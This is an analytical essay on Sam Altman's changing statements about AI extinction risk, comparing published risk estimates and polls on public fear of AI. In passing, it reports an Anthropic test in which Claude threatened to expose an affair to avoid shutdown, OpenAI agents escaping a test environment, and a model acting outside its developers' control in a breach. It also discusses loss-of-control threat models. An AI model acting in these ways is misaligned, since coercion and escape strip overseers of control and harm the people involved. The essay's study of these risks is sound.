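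Altman told her that a 10% risk was unacceptable. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the 10% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) describes it as the chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. The second is a much narrower event, with a shorter deadline than Hubinger's. In either case, Altman was rejecting someone else's number and not offering his own. He also insisted that OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would, which implies that he thinks the true figure is below 10%, consistent with his "very low" in July.

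Altman's proposed remedies had become more demanding. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported him saying that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the system. He did not think the industry was in a position to "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and understanding what models are doing. He hinted at a pact between the leading companies. Shontell reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) that he would have no trouble disappointing his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also acknowledged that AI could escape human control, as Umoh noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026).

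Altman said that Astra, by then on sale, posed no existential threat. He resisted calling the summer's incidents a total loss of control, although he said "it's all bad".

When Shontell asked how he felt about the future after a week of headlines about extinction, Altman said that many more people were now grappling with the issues and that he was "mostly grateful that's happening". He called it a conversation the world was overdue for. This is very hard to reconcile with his August complaint, because Coxon and Hubinger had just done what he accused AI builders of doing, in stronger terms and to a larger audience, and he welcomed the result. He may have seen a difference between a sincere alarm that leads to action and a slogan about 25%, but he didn't say so.

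*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported that in a post on X around then, Altman returned to the two fears he had described to Senra and wrote that safety meant keeping to a "narrow middle path" between them. He described OpenAI as being on "Team Humanity", whereas in 2017 he had written that humans might be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence".

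### "Some bad things" and a limit on superintelligence

By 4 October, Gary Marcus and others were attacking an interview Altman gave Politico for the launch of its newsletter *Decoded*. Altman said "that the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. On its own, the quote reads like indifference to catastrophe, and Marcus thought Altman was "saying the quiet part out loud", according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026).

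Elsewhere in the interview, Altman made clear that the bad things he meant were hacks, scams and misuse. He said he would not give up the gains from AI for a guarantee against them, because people would do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than harm. He excluded "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both the tradeoff and the exception. Countries accept a similar tradeoff with many technologies. For example, they allow cars although they know that some people will die in them, but they would not allow a car that might kill everyone.

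The distinction is reasonable, but it only works if people can tell the two kinds of harm apart in advance. The Hugging Face breach would count as tolerable because it was a hack, and as intolerable because a model was acting outside its developers' control. Altman had treated it as a warning of something larger. Someone who accepts major hacks in exchange for open access may be accepting the early stages of the harms he says nobody should accept.

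In the interview, Altman distanced himself from "the stricter AI safety people" and said there was "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would cover only frontier models. Three weeks earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Altman had backed him the same day. So by the time of the interview both men thought development was going too fast, but they disagreed about how much ordinary harm to tolerate and how strict the rules should be.

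Vanity Fair also published an interview with Altman in early October that bears more directly on his August complaint. *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese account by 赵, reports that he called the chance of AI ending civilisation non-zero and said this was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. Asked about the theory that extinction talk is a marketing trick or a way to keep out newcomers, he agreed that some people were using the risk as an excuse for concentrating power, as he had suggested to Senra, but said this did not make the risk any less real. He also described halting the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed OpenAI's safety standards.

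His most ambitious proposal came on 30 November, in a post he signed with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *People must remain in control of the future* begins with the benefits of AI, including new businesses, and then argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The frontier developers would agree on a ceiling. Before passing it, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for the next level, and the ceiling could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, covers the suggested measure, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next.

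Altman's reasoning has changed since 2015, when he feared a machine with the wrong goal. In November he and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On that view, alignment research alone can't solve the problem, because the size of the gap between people and machines is itself dangerous. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

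But they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A shared limit is a sensible response to the race that Altman parodied in August. Until the other companies agree to one, OpenAI remains in that race and continues to build AI while warning of its dangers.

### Did he change his mind, his tone or his audience?

| Date | Setting | Extinction? | Probability? | Remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
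| 2015 | Personal blog | Yes, at length | No | Government regulation |
| 2015 | Technology conference | "End of the world", joking | "Probably most likely", joking | No |
| January 2023 | Venture-capital event | "Lights out for all of us" | No | None in the quoted remark |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate | No, "significant harm" | No | Licences, standards, audits |
| 30 May 2023 | Joint public statement | Yes | No | A "global priority", no policy |
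| May 2025 | Senate | No | No | Opposed advance approval |
| June 2025 | Personal blog | No | No | Solve alignment, then spread access |
| 30 July 2026 | TMZ, Capitol Hill | Yes, when asked | "Very low" | No |
| 2 September 2026 | Axios, G20 meeting | No | No | Let safety work set the pace |
| 11 September 2026 | Fortune | Yes, when asked | Called 10% unacceptable | Safety cases, a pact between companies |
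| 4 October 2026 | Politico | No, loss of control | No | Light regulation, tolerate lesser harms |
| October 2026 | Vanity Fair | End of civilisation | "Non-zero" | Common safety standards |
| 30 November 2026 | Post with Brockman | No, loss of control | No | Shared limits on superintelligence |

Altman may have come to think that AI was less dangerous than he had feared. In 2015 he wrote that humanity might not be able to survive superhuman AI, and in 2026 he said that the odds of extinction were very low. He had some reason to change his mind, since OpenAI had released one model after another to hundreds of millions of people and, as he told Axios, the world had coped.

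The order of events makes it hard to believe that Altman changed his mind about the danger. He would have had to become hopeful by 2021, despairing by early 2023, hopeful again by 2025 and worried again by September 2026. He has never retracted the 2015 post, and in October 2026 he cited the danger as a reason OpenAI exists. He also gave no odds in 2015 against which to measure a change, and may have thought even then that extinction was unlikely but worse than anything else that could happen. He did change his mind about how soon the danger would become practical. He dates that change to the Hugging Face breach, after which he thought "we're in a different league now". But the breach came before his August complaint, which makes the complaint harder to explain.

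A better explanation is that Altman's belief stayed steady while his tone varied. In nearly every statement he treats AI as a technology with enormous benefits and a small chance of ruin that depends on what people do. He mentioned both together at the venture-capital event in 2023, led with the benefits in 2025, and led with the danger in September 2026. If so, his complaint to Senra was about emphasis, and it applied to him as much as to anyone, because his "lights out for all of us" is at least as frightening as a 25% chance. The only way he consistently differs from the people he mocked is that he won't give a probability.

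A change of tone can't explain Altman's record on policy. He asked for licences in 2023 and called advance approval disastrous in 2025, and these are different positions with different consequences for his company. The political climate may explain the change better. In 2023 senators were worried about harm and eager to regulate, while by 2025 people in Washington were talking about beating China. His current position, with light rules for ordinary harms and hard limits for superintelligence, partly reconciles the two earlier positions, but he adopted it only after the breach.

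The remaining suspicion is that Altman tells each audience what suits it. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* compares his G20 warning with a second Axios interview, published on 7 September, in which he said there had never been a better time to start a company. Its writer thought this was "a company managing two audiences at once", with optimism for a public that had turned against AI and sober warnings for governments that might regulate it. The 2023 Senate hearing and his pitch about small businesses to Senra's audience of founders both fit this pattern.

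But Mike Allen of Axios conducted both September interviews, so anyone who read Axios that week could see both messages. Altman was bleak with Theo Von, whose listeners were the kind of ordinary people he later said the industry had scared, and he told Fortune's business readers that he would defy his investors. An explanation that allows for hidden audiences, such as regulators or his own worried staff, could account for anything he said.

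Altman's answers probably differed more because of the questions than because of the audiences. When Senra asked why the public mistrusts AI, Altman talked about the industry's image. Shontell asked him about extinction, in a week when Anthropic staff were predicting it, and he talked about when to stop.

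## Replies from AI safety researchers and other critics

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, replied that it was wrong to call this a messaging issue, because the details of AI risk are themselves frightening. He also asked what odds Altman himself would give. Nikola Jurkovic, another AI safety researcher, said that the industry's communication problem comes from the stakes and from its own leaders' estimates. On that view, it is hard for a chief executive to sound reassuring about a product he thinks could kill everyone.

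Altman had partly answered Adler's question in July, when he called the odds "very low". If he believes that, it makes sense that he finds talk of 25% needlessly scary, but TMZ's report of the exchange includes no reasoning for his estimate.

Adler addressed whether the danger is real, and Jurkovic addressed what follows if a leader believes in it. Much of the argument mixes up these two questions with a third, whether warnings do any good. A person could consistently think that 25% is far too high, that an executive who believes it should say so anyway, and that hearing it has not helped the public.

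### People who agreed, and people who blamed Altman

TBPN, a podcast that OpenAI bought three months later, was already airing Altman's argument in January. According to TBPN Digest's *AI needs a Steve Jobs* (2026), AI leaders were feeding public scepticism by talking about existential risk, and would do better to describe what people could achieve with AI. The summary names Altman and Amodei among the leaders at fault. It attributes the backlash to four complaints: AI steals copyrighted work, produces poor material, eliminates jobs and uses too many resources. Extinction isn't on the list, which counts against the view that extinction talk caused most of the backlash.

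Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, made a more serious accusation in April, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reported that authorities found a manifesto warning of human extinction and threatening murder. Lehane said that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and blamed "doomers". The technology writer Om Malik, in *Eat your words* (2026), dismissed this as a political operative shifting the blame. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* noted at the time that the attacks on the house had started a fierce debate over how safety advocates talk.

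That spring Altman also called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Casey Newton, the Platformer columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, responded much as Adler would in August. In *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he wrote that the executives were surer than ever that powerful AI was a few years away, and that the public increasingly believed them. If AI might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, as Altman once wrote, Newton thought people were bound to "freak out" eventually, though he hoped they would do so without violence.

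Others held Altman personally responsible. In March a commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised him and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for blaming everyone but themselves for the loss of confidence in AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reviewed Altman's record and pointed out that he and the other executives had signed the 2023 extinction statement voluntarily. Both articles came out before the Senra interview, but their criticism still mostly applies. It is fair, but it shows only that Altman was inconsistent, since he could have helped to cause the problem and still have described it correctly.

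In his post of 16 August, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem, but he did not think that he or any other leader had mainly caused it by warning about risks. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people have suspected for decades that companies and governments are finding new ways to cheat them, and that AI is just the latest instance. This explanation is plausible, but it also suits Amodei, who was accused of scaring the public, and like Altman he offered no survey to support it.

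In *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), Gary Marcus recalled that a Bloomberg reporter once asked Altman why people should trust him, and that Altman answered, "You shouldn't." Marcus agreed. He was equally scornful of Huang's reassurances and of Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Better messaging from either camp would be unlikely to win over a listener as distrustful as Marcus.

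Five days after the interview, *Think people hate AI now*, published in the newsletter Transformer, quoted a post by the writer Tyler Austin Harper alongside Altman's remarks. In the quoted post, Harper was sceptical of the industry partly because its supposed geniuses had failed to foresee that promising layoffs at best and extinction at worst was a "non-savvy PR move". Harper and Altman agree that the pitch was terrible, but Altman concludes that the industry should change it, while Harper concludes that people who could misjudge something so obvious may be misjudging other things too.

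### Where the 25% comes from

On 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei interviewed Amodei on stage at a conference in Washington and asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported that he was more interested in the other 75%, the chance that things go "really, really well".

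Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" doesn't specify an outcome or a date. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, so a reader could easily take his 25% as that chance. TechRadar took the phrase to cover serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems that societies depend on, as well as existential risks. Amodei's words fit either reading. His two percentages also add up to 100, which leaves no room for AI to turn out mixed or merely disappointing. He was probably giving a rough sense of the balance, not a calculated estimate.

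Eleven months later, Altman's impression turned Amodei's estimate into "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world". That outcome is worse than the one Amodei described, and the wording has the people building AI cause it. But Amodei had left himself open to the caricature. He gave a number for a disaster he hadn't defined, so people were likely to supply their own definition.

### Why the estimates can't be averaged

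After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. In November Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of a much broader set of disasters at "maybe 20%" within a year. The blogger Alex Wennerberg quotes both in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026).

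On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean the risk of losing control of AI (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

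| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Altman, July 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | "Very low" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | Above 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control, as Mowshowitz reads it | A year | Nearer 10% than 1%, higher at full speed |
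| Christiano, November 2026, in Mowshowitz's summary | Things "end disastrously" | None given | 50%, if developers press ahead as fast as they can |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Misaligned AI stops you living normally | A year | "Maybe 20%" |

These estimates cover different outcomes, so averaging them would not produce a meaningful probability. Shlegeris's 20% includes death, enslavement, and collateral damage such as a major war or the release of biological weapons. Hubinger's 10% refers to everyone dying, so a war that killed 50 million people would fall within Shlegeris's estimate but outside Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. It also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on the methods behind modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

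The different time spans make the estimates just as hard to compare. Converting Shlegeris's one-year figure into a ten-year one depends on assuming the same risk every year. He did not say that, and he may well think that most of the risk falls in a short period while AI overtakes people. If the risk were constant, his 20% a year would mean about an 89% chance of disaster over a decade, since the chance of avoiding it would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Hubinger's 10% over a decade would be only about 1% a year.

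Some of the figures also depend on what people do. Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He also wants developers to pause, and would presumably give a lower number if they did, so his forecast is partly a warning about that choice. Multiplying it by the 50% chance of a disastrous end, to get 17% for the coming year, would be valid only if the 50% applied specifically to cases where superintelligence arrives within the year, and Mowshowitz doesn't say in his summary that it does.

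The forecasters also read each other's work and argue from the same incidents, so their estimates aren't independent. Five forecasters agreeing on 10% is much weaker evidence than five separate experiments agreeing would be.

### What the estimates rest on

These estimates are personal judgements about a chain of events, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Christiano described his version of the chain in some detail.

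He notes that AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI. As it improves, companies get more and better research labour, which speeds up the next improvement. If this process runs quickly enough to reach superintelligence, he thinks developers will quite likely find that they can't control what they are making. They could then try to stop, but he thinks their security is too weak for that to be safe, because someone might steal a model they were holding back or the techniques for building it. He also doubts that their risk assessment methods are mature enough for them to notice the trouble in time.

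Parts of this are easy to support. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by June, and OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July. Whether such developments will lead to a permanent loss of control is a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz observed that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Events have since moved towards that picture, which counts in Christiano's favour, but he formed it before most of the evidence existed.

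Some sceptics reject the first step of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in an open letter that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can go on rising from mice to people to machines. Any intelligent system, he wrote, is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that he needed no grand theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He added that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that models had since gone from being unable to add two trophies and one to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the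 equations of fluid flow.

Alexander wins that exchange, at least on the record of predictions. But he is defending the claim that AI will become smarter than people. The probabilities in the table also depend on what such systems will try to do and whether people will be able to stop them, and informed people differ widely on both.

If life is still normal in November 2027, that will do little to settle the disagreement between Shlegeris and a sceptic who put the risk at zero. Shlegeris gave that outcome an 80% chance, and the sceptic would have predicted it with only a little more confidence.

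### The charge that it is marketing

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and critic of the AI business, and Paris Marx, a left-wing technology critic, have a very different objection from Adler's. They argue that extinction talk is hype that draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Wennerberg reports that Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates what the companies' products can do. At a talk for Marx's book *Hyperscale*, the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why extinction activists and data-centre protesters seemed so far apart.

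The financial version of this charge is that frightening claims about AI help companies impress investors. OpenAI badly needs to do so, since Windows Central put its planned spending on computing in 2026 at about twice its revenue. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to Anthropic. The commentator Rob Wiblin had seen it as a sign of seriousness that Anthropic was giving up huge revenue by holding back a dangerous model. The post argues that the model might not have been ready, and that frightening claims about it were useful before a share sale.

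Altman made the same argument in April, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, the model it had judged too dangerous for general release, according to *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic’s cyber model, Mythos*. That accusation looks weaker now, because by August OpenAI was restricting its own work on Astra over the model's possible hacking ability, the same danger he had accused Anthropic of playing up. Unless OpenAI had also taken up fear-based marketing, Anthropic's warning was reasonable.

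Hubinger's post drew the charge of fear marketing again in September. Axios reported that many people saw the post, which came weeks before Anthropic planned to go public, as either a terrible gaffe or a calculated use of fear to market the company. Those two readings are hard to reconcile, because a gaffe hurts the company and marketing is meant to help it. If observers couldn't agree whether the post helped or hurt, it was at best a risky advertisement.

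Other executives' statements are better evidence against the marketing theory. If fear of extinction sold AI, the companies with the most to sell would probably encourage it. But Fortune reported that Huang, whose company supplies the chips, has complained that sceptics are "scaring people from making the investments in AI". Jeff Bezos has dismissed the idea of an AI overlord as overhyped. Bill Gates told The New York Times in August that technology executives worry in private but tell each other not to say so, because it would hurt their fundraising. The theory also does not easily explain Coxon's warning, which he gave after resigning.

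All this evidence is about motives, but Marx's other complaint doesn't depend on them. Even a sincere warning about 2030 could draw attention away from a data centre being built next to someone's house in 2026. Researchers have run experiments to test whether such warnings have this effect. Sincere predictions can also be wrong. Wennerberg believes that safety researchers mean what they say, but declines to judge whether their predictions are true.

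Wennerberg does have an explanation for why so many people doubt the researchers' sincerity. He says Hubinger mentioned human extinction as if sharing a fun fact, and Shlegeris buried it under careful qualifications. He thinks most people who expected the world to end would be frantic, like the Stop AI protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and whose sincerity nobody questions. This is a little unfair, since oncologists also quote survival rates calmly. But unlike an oncologist, Hubinger works for a company that contributes to the danger he describes, because it builds frontier models.

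### Whether a builder who believes it should say so

Suppose two people each run an AI company and believe there is a 10% chance that the technology will kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected toll of 800 million. Both keep building, but only one of them talks about the risk on stage.

If an AI builder keeps his estimate of the risk to himself, his employees and his government live with a danger they don't know about. The employees can't question his estimate or resign over it, and the government can't pass a law in response. His silence is more comfortable for customers, but few people would praise a drug company for its reassuring tone if it had privately put the chance of a fatal defect at 10%.

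The outspoken builder gives them the chance to respond, but whether he should carry on depends on what would happen if he stopped. A more careless rival might take the lead and raise the danger to 12%. In that case he lowers the risk by two percentage points by staying, which saves an expected 160 million lives, and his choice is defensible on his own figures. If the risk would fall to 9% without him, his choice is wrong by his own figures. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the 10% alone, but once he has said it, they know to ask what the risk would be if he stopped.

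Altman's joke about racing the "bad guys" depends on that missing number. Several people who have left OpenAI go further than he did. Transformer quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, as saying that the companies are "rationalizing why they need to win". Richard Ngo, who left in 2024, thinks that nearly everyone still at OpenAI or Anthropic has become a cog, too frightened to use the influence they stayed to gain. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS interview carried by OPB that Coxon spent only a few months at Anthropic before concluding that no private company could develop AI safely while competing with rivals and with China.

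These are reasons to stop building, but they don't support having people who continue say less about the danger, which is roughly what Altman seemed to want. His position falls between those of the two builders, because he admits the risk but won't put a number on it.

Altman could fairly reply that honesty does not require alarming people. A percentage without a defined outcome, a deadline or anything for the listener to do will frighten people without helping them, and Amodei's 25% lacked all three. *Eat your words* approvingly quotes the critic Kyle Chayka, who called the companies' message a "self-serving paradox" in which the technology is so dangerous that the public must put "blind faith" in the few businesses building it. Altman has a similar worry, that people use fear to justify gathering power, but Chayka was describing AI companies in general, presumably including OpenAI.

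### Whether saying so does any good

Some people who warn about AI plan their warnings for effect. Anthropic once ran a test in which Claude, working as an email assistant at an invented company, threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026) quoted the remark in March. Framing the test this way doesn't make the result false, but people who suspect that the industry stages its scares will find the remark useful.

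The effect of years of warnings is hard to judge. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, published in September, Newton (2026) wrote that AI companies are flawed messengers because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that favour themselves. He could therefore understand why the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as a fantasy. Then the resignation post of Coxon, a young researcher, reached 159 million views and brought the subject to the centre of public conversation in a way that the chief executives had not. He may have been more believable because he had stopped building AI, though he also had good timing, since OpenAI had published worried blog posts of its own the previous weekend.

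If Newton is right that the public regarded extinction as a fantasy before September, fear of extinction is unlikely to be why people disliked AI, which weakens Altman's complaint. Wennerberg still wrote in November, after Coxon's post, that very few people outside a small community take such predictions seriously. The public may have ignored the warnings about extinction and believed those about jobs. Newton wrote in April that the public increasingly believed the executives and was appalled, and Transformer warned that people will be much angrier if AI takes their work than they are now about data centres. Both would fit that explanation. But these are the impressions of people who write about AI for a living, and they may not be good judges of what everyone else has heard.

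## Whether warnings from AI leaders made the public afraid

Altman's claim holds only if people heard the AI industry's warnings, believed them, and became more afraid of AI, or more opposed to it, than they would otherwise have been. The last condition is the hardest to check. During the same years, ChatGPT arrived, faked videos spread and companies began building enormous data centres, and no poll can measure how Americans would have felt about AI if all of that had happened without the warnings.

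Polls on AI are also easy to misread, because small differences in method produce large differences in the answers. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, only 26% viewed AI favourably (The Washington Times, 2026). Of everything NBC asked about, only Iran was rated lower. Yet *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported that 56% of 2,011 registered voters surveyed by HarrisX in July viewed AI favourably. Opinion is unlikely to have improved by 30 points in between. About 28% of NBC's sample took neither side, compared with 8% of HarrisX's, so HarrisX probably got people with mild opinions to choose.

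The surveys useful for testing Altman's claim are therefore those that repeat the same question for years. Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run trends, says such data on AI is rare.

### Concern since 2021

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, when the wording was slightly longer, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in December 2022 and 52% by the first week of August 2023. It has hardly moved since, and was again 52% in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

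The 14-point jump in 2023 fits Altman's claim, but Pew's figures can't show whether the warnings or the arrival of ChatGPT mattered more. During those eight months, Altman made his "lights out for all of us" remark, and he and Amodei signed the statement on extinction. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two weeks before the December survey, so most Americans also first came across a capable chatbot during those months.

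The three years after the jump fit his theory less well. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, and in early June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development. Yet Pew's figure rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, a change that could be due to chance.

The average stayed steady, but views in two age groups moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same warnings, so something else must have affected them differently, and jobs are an obvious candidate. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73%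 in 2026.

Answers to other repeated poll questions changed more than answers to Pew's. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, reports that 40% of Americans thought AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share fell for two years while the warnings continued, then rose again.

The British polling firm YouGov asks people whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The share answering "negative" rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and was 46% in a survey of 1,099 adults in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The whole rise therefore came before Amodei's 25% estimate and during Altman's calmest year, when he was writing about a gentle singularity.

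Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs fits the end of that rise better. But the share of employed people who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, whereas it should have risen if the warning had frightened workers. It was back up to 41% by April 2026. The share worried about losing their own job or hours barely moved between July 2023, when it was 35%, and April 2026, when it was 36%.

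Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked a similar question in different words, found a larger change. The share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. So workers may have become more worried about their own jobs recently, but this worry is much less common than the belief that AI will eliminate other people's jobs.

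### Fear of extinction before and after May 2023

YouGov has also asked Americans how concerned they are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked eight weeks before Altman, Amodei and others signed the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, and again that November.

| Date of survey | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
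| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The April and November figures come from two separate YouGov (2023) polls. The three-point fall is close to what chance could produce in samples of those sizes, so concern may not have declined. But it is very unlikely that concern was much higher six months after AI leaders' most prominent joint warning than before it.

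Altman could object that earlier warnings had already caused the fear seen in April. He had spoken of "lights out" in January, and in March a widely reported open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That is possible, but the later figures don't follow the warnings closely. Concern dropped to 36% by the end of 2024 and then recovered in the first half of 2025.

The question also has a weakness, because someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely could still answer "somewhat concerned" given how terrible it would be. When pollsters ask how likely it is, the answers vary widely with the wording. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity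 and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters, polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months. "Destroy humanity" may sound looser than "go extinct", and the second poll covered registered voters rather than all adults.

People who follow the subject may be more afraid. In the late 2024 survey, according to MarketingProfs, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. The first group had presumably heard more of the warnings but also seen more of the technology, and some may have read about AI because it already worried them.

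Liberals and conservatives have also diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The executives had addressed both groups. Liberals may have found them more believable, or may have come to trust the companies and the government less. In either case, the warnings alone don't explain why concern rose only among liberals.

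### What people say worries them

Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms from AI, according to *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Job loss was the most common concern, at 64%, followed by people becoming unable to think without AI (56%), misinformation (52%), and then crime and mass surveillance. Respondents worried far more often about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Anthropic has an interest in what such surveys find, but this result does little to favor a company best known for warning about loss of control.

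Electricity can rank as the top concern when a poll offers it as an option. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about rising electricity rates and 64% said it was not good to build data centres quickly. In Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, which made data centres less welcome than nuclear plants. Little of this worry comes from what Amodei or Altman has said about extinction.

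The worry about children is harder to connect to AI in particular, because YouGov asked about technology in general. In that poll, 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, 84% about misinformation and 83% about privacy. About 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, roughly half the share concerned about each of the other harms.

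Most of these surveys found distrust of AI companies. In Anthropic's, only 15% trusted the companies to manage what they make. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% the year before. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Trust and general opinion of AI had both been improving until 2025, then fell. This is consistent with Amodei's "crisis of trust", but the influence could run the other way, since people who dislike AI might come to distrust the companies that sell it.

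People's lists of their own worries are better evidence against blaming most of the fear on extinction talk than against Altman's complaint as a whole, because he also objected to predictions of mass unemployment. Job loss is at or near the top of most lists, and AI leaders have predicted it loudly. Those predictions could have frightened workers whether or not they are sound.

The same Anthropic survey casts some doubt on Altman's other complaint, that the industry has explained the benefits badly. Respondents chose their three greatest hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% picked curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, 12 points more than picked helping disabled people, which came second. People have evidently heard the pitch that he parodied and hope it comes true, but they are still worried. Altman could answer that the industry has never made his preferred pitch, about freedom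 and small businesses, often enough for anyone to know whether it would work.

### Experiments with headlines and messages

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from other causes of fear, which a trend in public opinion can't do. If researchers choose at random who reads a warning, any difference between the groups afterwards is due to the warning or to chance.

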